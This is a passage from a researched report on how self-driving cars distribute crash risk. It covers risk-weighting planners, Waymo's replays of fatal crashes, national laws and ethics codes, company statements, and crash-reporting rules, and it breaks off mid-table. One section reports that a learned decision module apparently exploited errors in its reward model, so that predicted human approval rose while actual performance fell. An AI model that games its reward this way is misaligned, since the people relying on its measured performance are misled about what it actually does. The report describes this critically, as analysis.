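For example, a car might be about to overtake a cyclist. On path A it stays in its lane and passes close by. On path B it crosses the centre line to leave more room, which brings it closer to an oncoming car. The numbers below are invented, and the example leaves out the car's own passengers.

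| Path | Person | Collisions per million passes | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cyclist | 12 | 0.5 | 6 |
| A | Oncoming driver | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | Cyclist | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B | Oncoming driver | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |

If both people have a weight of 1, the total risk is 7 on path A and 8 on path B, so a planner that minimises total risk picks A. A planner that protects whoever is worst off compares the highest individual risk on each path, which is 6 on A and 4 on B, and picks B. Both planners use the same probabilities and injury estimates, so better sensors would not make them pick the same path. Choosing between the two formulas involves a moral judgement, even though a collision is very unlikely on either path.

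The choice matters more across a whole fleet. If a harm of 0.5 means a 50% chance of serious injury, then over ten million passes path A would cause serious injuries to about 60 cyclists and 10 drivers, and path B to about 40 of each. Path A would cause about ten fewer serious injuries in total, but about 60 of its 70 would be to cyclists.

Weights can change the result too. If the cyclist's risk counts for more than 1.5 times the driver's, path B also has the lower weighted total. An engineer might raise that weight only because passengers dislike passing so close to cyclists, but raising it is still a design decision, made in advance, about who bears the risk. Leaving every weight at 1 is also such a decision. Philosophers disagree about whether risks call for different moral reasoning from harms that are certain to happen, but a planner that considers other people's risk needs weights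 either way.

### Several principles in one formula

In the 2021 paper, Geisslinger and colleagues argue that no single principle distributes risk acceptably, and they show how each can fail:

- Minimising total risk ignores who bears it.
- Minimising the differences between people's risks can favour a disaster that everyone shares. It would choose two certain deaths over an option in which one person is safe and the other has a 1% chance of a trivial injury.
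- Minimising the worst possible harm ignores probability. Suppose one option carries a 1% chance that one person suffers a harm of 1, while everyone else is safe. The other option certainly inflicts a harm of 0.99 on everyone. This principle chooses the second option, however many people it injures.

Their solution is to give each principle a weight and add the results. The later planner also includes responsibility:

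J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

J_B is the average risk, J_E is the average difference between people's risks, J_M is the worst possible harm, and J_R is a discount for people responsible for the danger. These four terms and the risk limit represent five principles.

In the cyclist example, the average risk is 3.5 on path A and 4 on path B, and the differences in risk are 5 and 0, so the combined formula picks B unless the weight on average risk is more than ten times the weight on equality. The worst-harm term makes no difference because hitting the cyclist would cause a harm of 0.5 on either path. The researchers describe this term as giving priority to the worst-off, but it does not protect the person facing the highest *risk*, which was the earlier reason for choosing B.

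The worst-harm term could also easily overwhelm the others, because everyday risks are a few in a million while harms can be close to 1. The planner therefore shrinks harm by raising it to a power. For instance, a harm of 0.5 raised to the tenth power is about 0.001. The choice of power affects the car's behaviour as much as the weights do, but it would be much harder to explain to the public.

The responsibility term is a simple version of Kauppinen's idea that people who create a danger should bear more of it. The planner works out where each road user could go while obeying the traffic rules. If a possible collision lies outside a road user's area, the planner treats that person as responsible and gives their risk less weight, but never zero. It also assigns motor vehicles a small share of responsibility because of their mass. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that software cannot recognise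 every good excuse for breaking a rule, and they leave open how much less a rule-breaker's risk should count.

The formula can also be applied to a trolley case, as the 2021 paper shows. If the car must kill either one person or five, the total risk is 1 or 5, while equality and worst harm are tied. The car therefore kills the one if total risk has any positive weight. If hitting the five would instead do each of them a harm of only 0.2, the totals are equal and the other two principles favour hitting the five. The weights would determine the choice in both situations in advance, without anyone having written a rule for either.

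### Where the risk went in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing planners. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were dangerous situations written by hand. The researchers compared three planners. The ethical one used the formula with equal weights, the selfish one minimised only the car's own risk, and the standard one did not account for risk.

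Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison focused on the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one moved some risk from vulnerable road users to the car, and their risk fell by more than the car's rose. Vulnerable road users still faced higher risk than the car's occupants because they have no vehicle around them.

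This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the ethical planner minimised much the same quantity that the researchers then measured. Harm in simulated crashes is a more independent test, and harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The researchers also could not test the responsibility term, because other road users in the simulation followed fixed routes and never reacted to the car. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) reported that the algorithm had been tested only in simulation and that road tests with a research vehicle would follow.

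In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise the Munich planner for estimating everyone's risk from the car's point of view. When a self-driving car moves through another driver's blind spot, its software may have the car's exact path, but the other driver does not know that path. The manoeuvre can therefore be riskier from the other driver's perspective than from the car's.

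Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that could minimise the risk from the car's perspective, the risk from other road users' perspectives or the average of the two. They ran it in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, most of them at T-junctions. Compared with minimising only the car's risk, minimising the average raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the others' risk gave the worst overall result because it exposed the car to so much danger.

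The averaging planner was not always more cautious. It accelerated into a narrow gap in merging traffic when other drivers could predict the car's movements well, but slowed down and waited for a larger gap when they were less certain. The researchers had to set that uncertainty by hand because models of how people predict a self-driving car are still at an early stage. The other vehicles in these simulations also did not react to the car, although real drivers might brake when it pulls out.

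### Learning the trade-off

A planner can also learn how to balance risks. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Li and Okhrin (2025) trained driving software called EthicAR this way in *Learning to Drive Ethically*. It gained 25 points for reaching its destination and lost 15 for leaving the road, 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A separate risk score, built from Geisslinger's average-risk, equality and worst-harm terms, had to stay below a fixed limit. High-risk moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the training process replayed them more often.

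EthicAR trained on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo's cars, and Li and Okhrin tested it on 75 others. The traffic was Waymo's data, but the driver had nothing to do with Waymo's own software. With the strictest limit on cost, the average risks were:

| Driver | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| EthicAR, counting only the car's risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
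| EthicAR, counting everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The version of EthicAR that counted everyone's risk also kept the car itself safer than the version that counted only the car's risk, except with the loosest limit, when the car was slightly less safe. The difference between the two versions is uncertain because results varied widely between scenarios. A collision usually endangers both parties, so avoiding it helps both. The interests of two road users conflict only when moving away from one danger brings the car closer to another.

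In one test, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The software with no penalty for risk tried to squeeze past, while EthicAR stayed behind. But Li and Okhrin assumed the car could perceive its surroundings reliably. They also estimated the risk to pedestrians and cyclists from the routes those people actually took, which a real car couldn't know in advance, with some random error added.

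In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to use human preferences to teach software what to do in forced choices. Their module takes over when braking cannot prevent a collision. They used 200 invented scenarios, each described by 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians on each path. Two people from a college population compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethical one. A second model learned to predict their choices and rewarded the module for outcomes it predicted they would prefer.

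The module chose the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties 42.5% of the time with human feedback, and up to 90.3% of the time when the researchers replaced that feedback with a hand-written reward. They conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice to minimising casualties and that the module learned this preference accurately.

A training failure seems at least as likely. Swerving left was correct in half of the scenarios, so a program that always did so would have scored about 50%, but the module trained on human feedback never swerved left. A moral preference for self-sacrifice would not obviously favour right over left. The researchers also found that predicted human approval stopped improving while actual performance kept falling, which is a common sign that software is exploiting errors in its reward. Such errors are hard to avoid with only two raters. The module could not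 brake, so its choices also provide little evidence on Davnall's question of whether a car should swerve or brake in a straight line.

These planners show that engineers can program or train software to trade one person's risk against another's, but they are not evidence of how the cars now carrying passengers do it.

### Whether a learned driver leaves anything to program

Himmelreich raised an objection to trolley cases that Keeling calls the impossible deliberation argument. Answers drawn from trolley cases are explicit rules, such as choosing the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance of survival. Driving software increasingly relies on neural networks, which learn from examples and contain no such rules. If engineers don't write the car's decisions as rules, they have no place in the software to put the philosopher's answer.

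Keeling accepts that this objection defeats any proposal to have the car itself work through a rule like Leben's. But he replies that a moral theory can explain what makes an action right without being a method for making decisions. A utilitarian, for example, believes that good consequences make actions right, but may still think people do more good by acting out of gratitude or kindness than by calculating consequences. In the same way, philosophers can explain what matters in a collision, and engineers can use that explanation when they design and test the software.

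The planners described above suggest that Keeling conceded slightly too much. The Munich planner uses a neural network to predict what others will do, but it chooses a path with an explicit formula, and programmers can add a rule to that formula. EthicAR learns to drive, but people set its penalties, at 15 points for hitting a cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. Even when software only imitates human drivers, people choose which drivers it copies and which tests it must pass. Geisslinger and colleagues, drawing on other writers, note that a car that learns by watching people learns what is common, which may not be what is ethical.

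A bigger difficulty for Keeling is turning a philosophical principle into a design requirement. His example is Frances Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm. Roughly, it permits an act that saves several people and kills one if the death is part of the same event as the rescue, but not if the death is merely a means to it. This would forbid ramming Keeling's skidding motorcyclist to deflect him from a crowd. But a swerving car rarely saves others by means of hitting someone, so the principle would seldom rule out a swerve that saved more lives. It also doesn't help an engineer decide how much room to leave a cyclist.

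Moral principles are probably more practical for testing learned systems. Engineers could put a trained driving system through thousands of simulated passes, measure the room it leaves each road user and estimate how much weight it gives to each person's risk. People could then debate those weights even if they appeared nowhere in the code.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Simulation can also help show how often a car would have to choose. Waymo's researchers cite estimates that measuring a fleet's effect on fatal crashes would take more than 10 billion miles of driving, because such crashes are so rare. Counterfactual simulation needs less driving because it replays a recorded crash with a different driver to see what would have changed.

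*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. The researchers obtained records for 92 and replayed 72, after excluding crashes with no suitable passenger vehicle to replace and those on roads that Waymo's driverless service did not cover. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements without knowing who would use the results. The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulated runs. The software drove the vehicle whose unexpected action had started the crash (the initiator) in 52 runs and the vehicle that had to respond in 39.

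The software began each run far enough away to drive normally before the danger appeared. The simulation reproduced the limited range and delays of its sensors, and the other party did nothing to avoid the crash. The researchers ran each case five times and used the worst result.

Waymo's software avoided all 52 crashes in the initiator's role, mostly by obeying traffic lights, giving way and staying in its lane. In the responder's role, it avoided 32 of 39, made four less severe and left three unchanged. In those three, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

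In its public summary, Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the company stressed that the software had avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which it was struck from behind. That is accurate, but the four mitigated crashes were still serious. In each, another vehicle turned left across the car's path at the last moment:

| Impact speed with the human driver | Impact speed with Waymo | Highest risk of serious injury, before and after |
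|---|---|---|
| 43 mph | 35 mph | 48% to 37% |
| 51 mph | 29 mph | 29% to 12% |
| 39 mph | 13 mph | 11% to 0.7% |
| 42 mph | 24 mph | 29% to 13% |

The runs with pedestrians and cyclists are closest to the crashes philosophers imagine. The software avoided a collision in all 20 of these runs. In nine, a pedestrian crossed in front of the car without the right of way. The car could avoid hitting the pedestrian, so the software did not have to choose whom to hit.

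### How often a choice would be left

The 91 runs can be sorted by how close they came to a forced choice:

| Outcome | Runs | Room for a forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided without an urgent manoeuvre | 72 | None |
| Avoided by hard braking or steering | 12 | Only if someone else had been in the way |
| Hit the other vehicle with less severity | 4 | Only if another path was open and led to someone else |
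| Struck from behind | 3 | Little, since one car was stationary and another had just started moving |

Four-fifths of the runs therefore never became an emergency. In the other 19, Scanlon and colleagues generally did not know what other traffic had been nearby, because police reports describe the vehicles that crashed and seldom mention others, such as an unharmed cyclist in the next lane. A forced choice requires someone in the alternative path, and the simulated roads may have been emptier than the real ones.

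In one head-on case, an oncoming vehicle drifted into the car's lane, as in Nyholm and Smids's truck example, and the software avoided it by moving right within the lane. If a cyclist had been close to the kerb, the same movement might have endangered them. The replay cannot show whether the software would then have braked instead or faced a forced choice.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone else had blocked the only escape in a tenth of the 16 runs in which the car had to brake or steer hard. If the car had also detected that person in time, one or two of the 91 runs would have contained a forced choice. That still would not give a rate per mile, because every run was based on a fatal crash.

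The sample also leaves out some of the crashes most likely to involve an ethical choice. The researchers excluded roads with speed limits above 45 mph, where a car can swerve but not stop over a much wider range of distances. They replayed only crashes that human drivers had experienced, which may differ from those a self-driving fleet would have. A software fault could create dangers that no human driver in Chandler had met.

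Within those limits, the four remaining left-turn collisions fit predictions from both sides of the philosophical debate. Another driver's mistake started each one, as Goodall would expect. Scanlon and colleagues blame the collisions on a lack of time to act, which is consistent with Himmelreich's control argument.

### Comparison with an attentive driver

Many of the original drivers in Chandler were impaired, and some may have been distracted, so beating them is a modest achievement. In 2022, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared Waymo's software with a model of a better driver. The model, called NIEON, is never impaired and always has its eyes on the developing danger. No human drives this consistently. Its reaction time depends on how the danger unfolds, and it then brakes or steers as an alert person might. (Waymo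 later applied the model to a crash in Santa Monica in which one of its cars hit a child.)

The comparison used the 16 runs in which Waymo's software had to brake or steer hard:

| | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Collisions made less severe | 4 | 5 |
| Collisions not made less severe | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

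Waymo's software did better than the model, but only by two collisions out of 16. The model also approached each danger at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison covers only what happened once the emergency had begun. Driving well beforehand had a larger effect. Excluding the three rear-end collisions, Waymo's software responded to another party's mistake in 36 runs, and in 20 of them it needed no urgent manoeuvre. Changing how cars approach a junction may therefore reduce forced choices more than making them react faster.

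## What laws, official codes and companies say

Engineers have to choose the weights in a motion planner, and companies rarely publish them. But governments have restricted what engineers may choose, and some companies have described in general terms what their cars will do. These documents show which forced choices governments and companies have already settled in writing, but they are not evidence of how often such choices happen.

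### Germany's ethics code

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission of 14 people to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its members included academics, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules, four of which deal directly with unavoidable collisions:

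- *Rule 5.* Engineers should design the car, and limit where it drives, so that dilemmas do not arise in the first place.
- *Rule 7.* If harm is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals when this prevents injury to people.
- *Rule 8.* Nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- *Rule 9.* The car must not select victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and it must not offset victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

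The commission saw exceptions to Rule 7. Damage to a road tanker could cause an oil spill, and damage to the power grid could black out a city, so damaging property to spare one person might injure others later. The commission kept the simple rule because engineers could implement it with current technology and it would work in most cases.

Rule 8 draws on how German law treats human drivers. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but is not necessarily culpable. A court decides culpability afterwards on the facts of the case, and the commission doubted that anyone could turn such judgements into a general rule beforehand. However, the car will do something in a dilemma even without a rule for it, so rule 8 still leaves engineers with the decision.

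### Reducing injuries without trading lives

The ban on offsetting victims seems to contradict the permission to reduce injuries. A car that swerves into one person to avoid five reduces the number of injuries by offsetting one victim against five.

The ban follows a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments.

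The commission thought programming a car could be different, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand. On the same grounds, it thought software that minimises the number of victims could be acceptable if it lowered the risk to every road user equally.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose that cars sometimes have to kill either a group of five or someone walking alone, and that the group is straight ahead half the time. If cars always stay in their lane, an average of three people die each time. If cars minimise deaths, they always hit the lone walker, and one person dies. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the six is then a third as likely to die, but a person who always walks alone is twice as likely to die.

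The timing of the decision does not resolve the contradiction either, because engineers write all of a car's software, including any rule to hit one person instead of five, before they know who will be in front of it.

It may matter more whether the people are already in danger. The commission suggested that when several people are in immediate danger, and the only question is how many innocent people to save, choosing the option in which the fewest die seems reasonable. On this view, a car that was certain to hit one of two groups in the road could choose the smaller group, but it could not swerve onto the pavement and hit a bystander instead. The commission did not reach a consensus on this and recommended further study.

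The code's position on passengers is also incomplete. The commission held that a car's user has no duty to give up their life for others but may not sacrifice people who are not involved. In the earlier motorcyclist example, the helmeted rider takes part in traffic but did nothing to cause the emergency, and the code does not define "involved" precisely enough to determine whether she is protected. It is also unclear whether exposing the passenger to a 10% chance of death by hitting the wall counts as making her give up her life. Engineers could defend hitting the wall or the unhelmeted rider, and perhaps even the helmeted one, without clearly breaking the code.

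### From the code to the law

The German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules in August 2017, as the law firm Bird & Bird reported in *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Four years later, part of the code became a technical requirement for cars that drive without a human. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), required such cars to have an accident-avoidance system that follows certain priorities. The Bundestag, the German parliament, amended the bill before it became law in July 2021, but kept these priorities. They cover much less than the code:

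| Who or what is at risk | 2017 code | 2021 law |
|---|---|---|
| People or property | Protect people | Human life has the highest priority |
| People of different age or sex | Make no distinction | No weighting by personal characteristics |
| Few people or many | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | Only a general duty to avoid and reduce harm |
| Bystanders or people taking part in traffic | Do not sacrifice bystanders | No specific rule |
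| Passengers or others | Passengers have no duty to sacrifice themselves | No specific rule |

The law therefore settles the least controversial questions. It rules out acting on the strong preference for sparing young people that Awad and colleagues found in the Moral Machine, but it does not specify whether a car should hit one person or five. The bill's explanatory notes argue that no list of individual dilemmas could be complete, so the law should only set a framework for programmers.

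Even the priority of human life needs interpretation. If it were absolute, a car would have to break ten people's legs to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. Nobody would want that, so the planner must weigh a small risk of death against a large risk of injury, and the law does not specify how.

The law deals with Patrick Lin's example of a branch blocking the lane. If the car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it enters a safe state and suggests a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who may be far away and can approve it. The explanatory notes include a similar case, an obstacle on a road with a solid centre line. But the car has to handle sudden problems by itself, so a human decides only when there is time to think.

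### Rules outside Germany

A group of experts advising the European Commission treated crash dilemmas as part of ordinary risk management in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). They accepted that regulators may be unable to prescribe exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. In their view, the car's behaviour can still be ethical if it follows from how the car always distributes risk, and if that approach makes roads safer and treats different kinds of road users more equally.

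This resembles the Munich planner's approach. But safety and equality can conflict, as in the example of overtaking a cyclist. The experts' principle does not specify how much extra risk is acceptable for the sake of equality.

In 2022, the EU set binding conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Like the German law, the regulation forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics. It also forbids giving the lives of people outside the car less protection than the lives of those inside, an issue the German law leaves open. It does not forbid giving priority to the people outside.

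The United Nations' vehicle regulations, which many countries apply, cover dilemmas in less detail. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads such as motorways. It requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another one, but it does not rank victims for cases where every manoeuvre causes a collision. The UN's newer regulation on automated driving systems is broader and centres on a safety case, a manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe enough. The UK government devotes a chapter to that regulation in *Automated Vehicles*, a 2026 consultation paper on how safe self-driving cars must be in Great Britain.

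Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. Under the act, the government must write a statement of safety principles, which it will use to decide whether a self-driving car may use public roads. After a call for evidence in 2025, it published a draft in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles*. The draft has ten principles, and comments close on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The basic standard is that self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

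That standard works better for ordinary driving than for a forced choice. A careful driver slows down near a school, and engineers can measure whether a car does the same. But faced with Nyholm and Smids's oncoming truck and a pedestrian on the pavement, two careful drivers could act differently, and neither would have much time to think. The draft covers behaving predictably around other road users and protecting vulnerable ones, according to *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) by ITS UK, a transport technology industry association that supports the draft. Both principles seem to count against swerving onto the pavement, though they may not have been written for such a case.

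Japan's rules come close to requiring automated cars to minimise total harm. In *Automated Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Sakanoue describes a regulation under which the system must prevent collisions or reduce the damage as far as possible. The regulation does not specify whose harm to reduce first or how to compare one person's death with several injuries. Sakanoue finds it unclear whether the drafters had dilemmas in mind, and suggests that the government may have seen little need to discuss them because automated driving was then limited to low speeds on highways.

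Australia considered a separate ethical requirement and rejected it. Its National Transport Commission decided in 2018 that companies should certify their systems against 11 safety criteria, such as safe design and the ability to stop safely after a fault. It argued that these criteria already covered most ethical questions and that a separate ethical requirement could conflict with them. It conceded that the criteria might not help a car make decisions about human lives, but said that nobody could program such decisions.

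Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues, in *Government's Response to Ethical Dilemmas in Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, object with an example. A motorcyclist is following a self-driving car closely when a child appears from between parked cars. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist crashes into it and dies; otherwise, the car hits the child. They admit the example is unlikely, but it shows that braking in a straight line can also move the danger from one person to another. Most people would probably want the car to brake, since the motorcyclist chose to follow too closely. A car could meet all the Australian criteria whether or not it braked.

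In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle safety, while the states license drivers and write traffic laws. Software that drives a car does not clearly belong to either side of this division. In 2016 the federal government issued guidance that listed ethical considerations among 15 areas for companies to address. The government asked them to work out openly how their cars would resolve conflicts between different people's safety, with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. The version that replaced this guidance a year later listed 12 areas and left out ethics. Sakanoue notes that the 2016 guidance was not legally binding.

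The rules California adopted for driverless cars in 2018 require a company to certify that its cars can obey traffic laws and reach a safe state if the system fails, but they do not specify whom a car should protect in an unavoidable collision. American companies have therefore had more freedom than German ones to decide this, although they still have to consider how a court might rule after a crash.

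### What companies have published

For *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (2021), Martinho, Herber and colleagues studied what companies say about the ethics of self-driving cars. They started with the 66 companies that had permits to test self-driving cars in California in June 2020 and found 86 business and technical reports from 29 of them. They read the reports for statements about 21 ethical issues, then checked their reading with software that searched for related words. For comparison, they reviewed 238 academic publications on the same subject, more than half of which mentioned the trolley problem.

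None of the company reports discussed a trolley case, but Martinho and colleagues found what they call "nuanced allusions" to dilemmas. General Motors and Nvidia wrote about testing their cars on rare and dangerous situations, and Toyota wrote that no automated system was likely to prevent all crashes. Safety and cybersecurity was the most common topic, and no company addressed fairness or discrimination.

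Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles, came closest to stating a rule. It wrote that in an unavoidable collision, its vehicle could put the safety of people and occupied vehicles above its own cargo. Germany's rule 7 sets the same priority, which is easy for Nuro to adopt because its vehicles carry nobody. A taxi company that published an equally clear rule would have to state how it weighs its passengers' safety against other people's.

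To prevent dilemmas, Intel proposed that a car should slow down wherever its view is blocked, so that it could stop even if a child ran out from behind a parked car. With a half-second delay before braking at 7 m/s², a car can travel at about 20 mph if a person could appear 10 m ahead, but only at about 12 mph if the distance is 5 m. At 12 mph, a 400 m street takes about 75 seconds to drive, compared with 30 seconds at 30 mph. When the car is designed, somebody has to weigh the risk by deciding how close a hidden child might be and how much delay passengers should accept. Intel also wrote that its system would always brake in time unless the pedestrian was "running super-humanly fast", so its promise depends on an assumption about how fast people run.

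Companies may also have a legal reason for their silence about dilemmas. Martinho and colleagues describe an argument by the lawyer Stephen Wu about a manufacturer whose car could swerve towards a smaller group of people. If it swerved, the victims could argue that the manufacturer had targeted them deliberately and seek extra damages as punishment. If it stayed in its lane, more people would die, but the company might owe only ordinary compensation. The company's cheapest option in court would be software that only tries to avoid every collision, even though this could kill the most people if it failed. The argument simplifies the law, as Martinho and colleagues point out, but it gives companies a reason not to publish a rule for choosing victims, and perhaps not to write one at all.

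### Two public statements

Mercedes-Benz found that giving a clear answer was risky. In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a manager responsible for its driver assistance and safety systems, told the magazine *Car and Driver* that if one person could certainly be saved, it should be the one inside the car. One of his reasons was that if a car sacrificed its passenger, there was no way to know what would happen next to the people it had tried to save.

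After critical headlines, Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, denied that it had decided to favour passengers. It said that neither programmers nor automated systems had the right to weigh the value of human lives, and that choosing one person over another in this way would be illegal in Germany. The German ethics commission had first met about a week before the interview appeared, and one of the commission's members sat on Daimler's board.

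The retraction does not settle how the car should act in a crash. A car that does not weigh lives still has to brake, swerve or do both, and each option may endanger different people. Von Hugo's remark was also partly consistent with the later code, under which a passenger has no duty to die for others. However, saving the passenger by steering into a bystander would conflict with the code.

In 2026, David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, argued that the trolley problem is a myth because a self-driving car should, in theory, never be in a situation where it cannot prevent the accident. The French car website Caradisiac reported his view in *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* and responded, "Vraiment?" ("Really?").

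Its doubt that cars could prevent every accident was reasonable, since seven of the 91 runs in Waymo's own replays of fatal crashes still ended in a collision. Twohig may still be right that cars will never choose who lives and who dies, but the reason would be that a car facing an unavoidable collision has no alternatives or no time to compare them, not that it can prevent every accident.

### What the software could do without anyone writing it down

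Company reports are a poor guide to how the software works because companies write them for investors, customers and regulators. The Martinho study also included nothing from 37 of the 66 permit holders, and it left out blog posts and web pages, which companies can change or delete. The study is now partly out of date, since Apple, Uber and General Motors' Cruise have closed or sold their self-driving programmes.

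Even a complete and honest report might not mention forced choices. If a company's planner scored possible paths with the same formula in ordinary driving and in emergencies, as the Munich planner does, the company could truthfully say it had never told its cars whom to hit, even though the formula's weights for passengers, cyclists and other vehicles would determine that. To work out how a car made such a choice, an outsider would need the weights and the predictions the software made in the last second before the crash.

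German law does not guarantee access to that information. The 2021 bill requires a car's owner to store data after crashes, near misses and unplanned swerves. Its list of 13 kinds of data includes position, speed, acceleration and weather, but does not explicitly include the people and objects the car detected. From the listed data alone, an investigator could learn that a car had swerved, but not whether it had recognised someone in its new path. The bill's explanatory notes also allow the authorities, for a transitional period, to accept the manufacturer's declaration for technical requirements they cannot yet test.

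The ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics is especially hard to check from documentation alone. A neural network trained on human driving could learn to avoid children more strongly than adults, even if no engineer wrote such a rule. Some of that difference would be good driving, because children are more likely to run into the road. A regulator could test whether the software also weights their lives differently in a collision by running the same simulated emergency many times, with a child in some runs and an adult who moves identically in others, and comparing the car's paths.

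## Crash statistics: what hundreds of reports contain and leave out

Crash reports are better evidence than laws or company documents of how often a car has to choose between victims. A forced choice will almost always end with somebody hurt, and companies that run self-driving cars in the United States have to report most crashes that hurt someone. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and NHTSA keep the two main public collections of crash reports. In both, the companies write the reports about their own cars.

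### Two reporting systems

California has collected crash reports from companies that test self-driving cars since 2014. A company must file a form called the OL 316 within ten days of any collision on a public road that injures or kills someone or damages property, even if the damage is only a scratch or a test driver was driving manually. A company representative certifies the form under penalty of perjury. *Harnessing Generative AI for Text Analysis of California Autonomous Vehicle Crashes OL316* (El-Yabroudi, Pothuguntla and colleagues, 2025) describes its three pages. The first covers the company, the car and the damage to it. The second covers the other vehicle and any injuries, and has a box for a written account of the crash. The third has checkboxes for conditions such as weather, lighting and road surface.

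NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, requires the companies it names to report a crash anywhere in the country if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A crash therefore still counts if a person took over at the last moment. The order also covers Level 2 cars. Under the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that fails to report fully or truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

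The order defines a crash broadly. A car is involved if it hits something or if its steering or braking contributes to a collision between others. Suppose a self-driving car swerved out of a lorry's path and the lorry then hit a cyclist. If the swerve contributed to that collision, the company would have to report it, even though nothing had touched its car.

The current version took effect on 16 June 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it ended a one-day deadline for reports, and the most serious crashes are now due within five days. It also removed some minor crashes altogether:

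| Crash of a self-driving car | When the company must report it |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user | Within five days |
| Any other crash with more than $1,000 of damage | By the 15th of the next month |
| Up to $1,000 of damage, and the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month |
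| Up to $1,000 of damage, and another vehicle hit the car | Never |

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, NHTSA said it had designed the damage limits to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary car. Federal data from before and after June 2025 are therefore hard to compare, because other types of crash now make up a larger share of the total even if the cars drive the same way. The change matters little for finding forced choices, since a minor bump rarely involves unavoidable harm to a person.

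Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and parts of the written account. Readers are most likely to learn from the written account that, for example, a cyclist was in the next lane. NHTSA also warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that some crashes may appear more than once and that companies do not have to report how many miles they drive, so readers cannot calculate a crash rate from the federal reports alone.

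The reports leave out near misses, which NHTSA declined to add in 2026 because of the extra work for companies. The order also seems to exclude some injuries, because it defines a crash as an impact with another road user or with property. If a car braked so hard for a child that its own passenger broke a wrist, but it hit nothing, there would be no crash to report. Yet the car would have protected a pedestrian but injured its passenger, which is the kind of trade-off philosophers argue about.

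California's new rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, may eventually fill part of this gap. A background paper by the California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless cars in 2018. As the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies will have to provide data on hard braking, system failures and miles travelled, and report more collisions.

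### What 970 Californian reports contain

The largest recent analysis of the Californian forms is by Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*. They collected 970 reports, dated from October 2014 to March 2026. Waymo filed 424 of them under its current name, Cruise 239 and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, 142. The crashes fall into eight types:

| Type of crash | Reports | Share |
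|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the stopped car from behind | 266 | 27.4% |
| Other or ambiguous | 212 | 21.9% |
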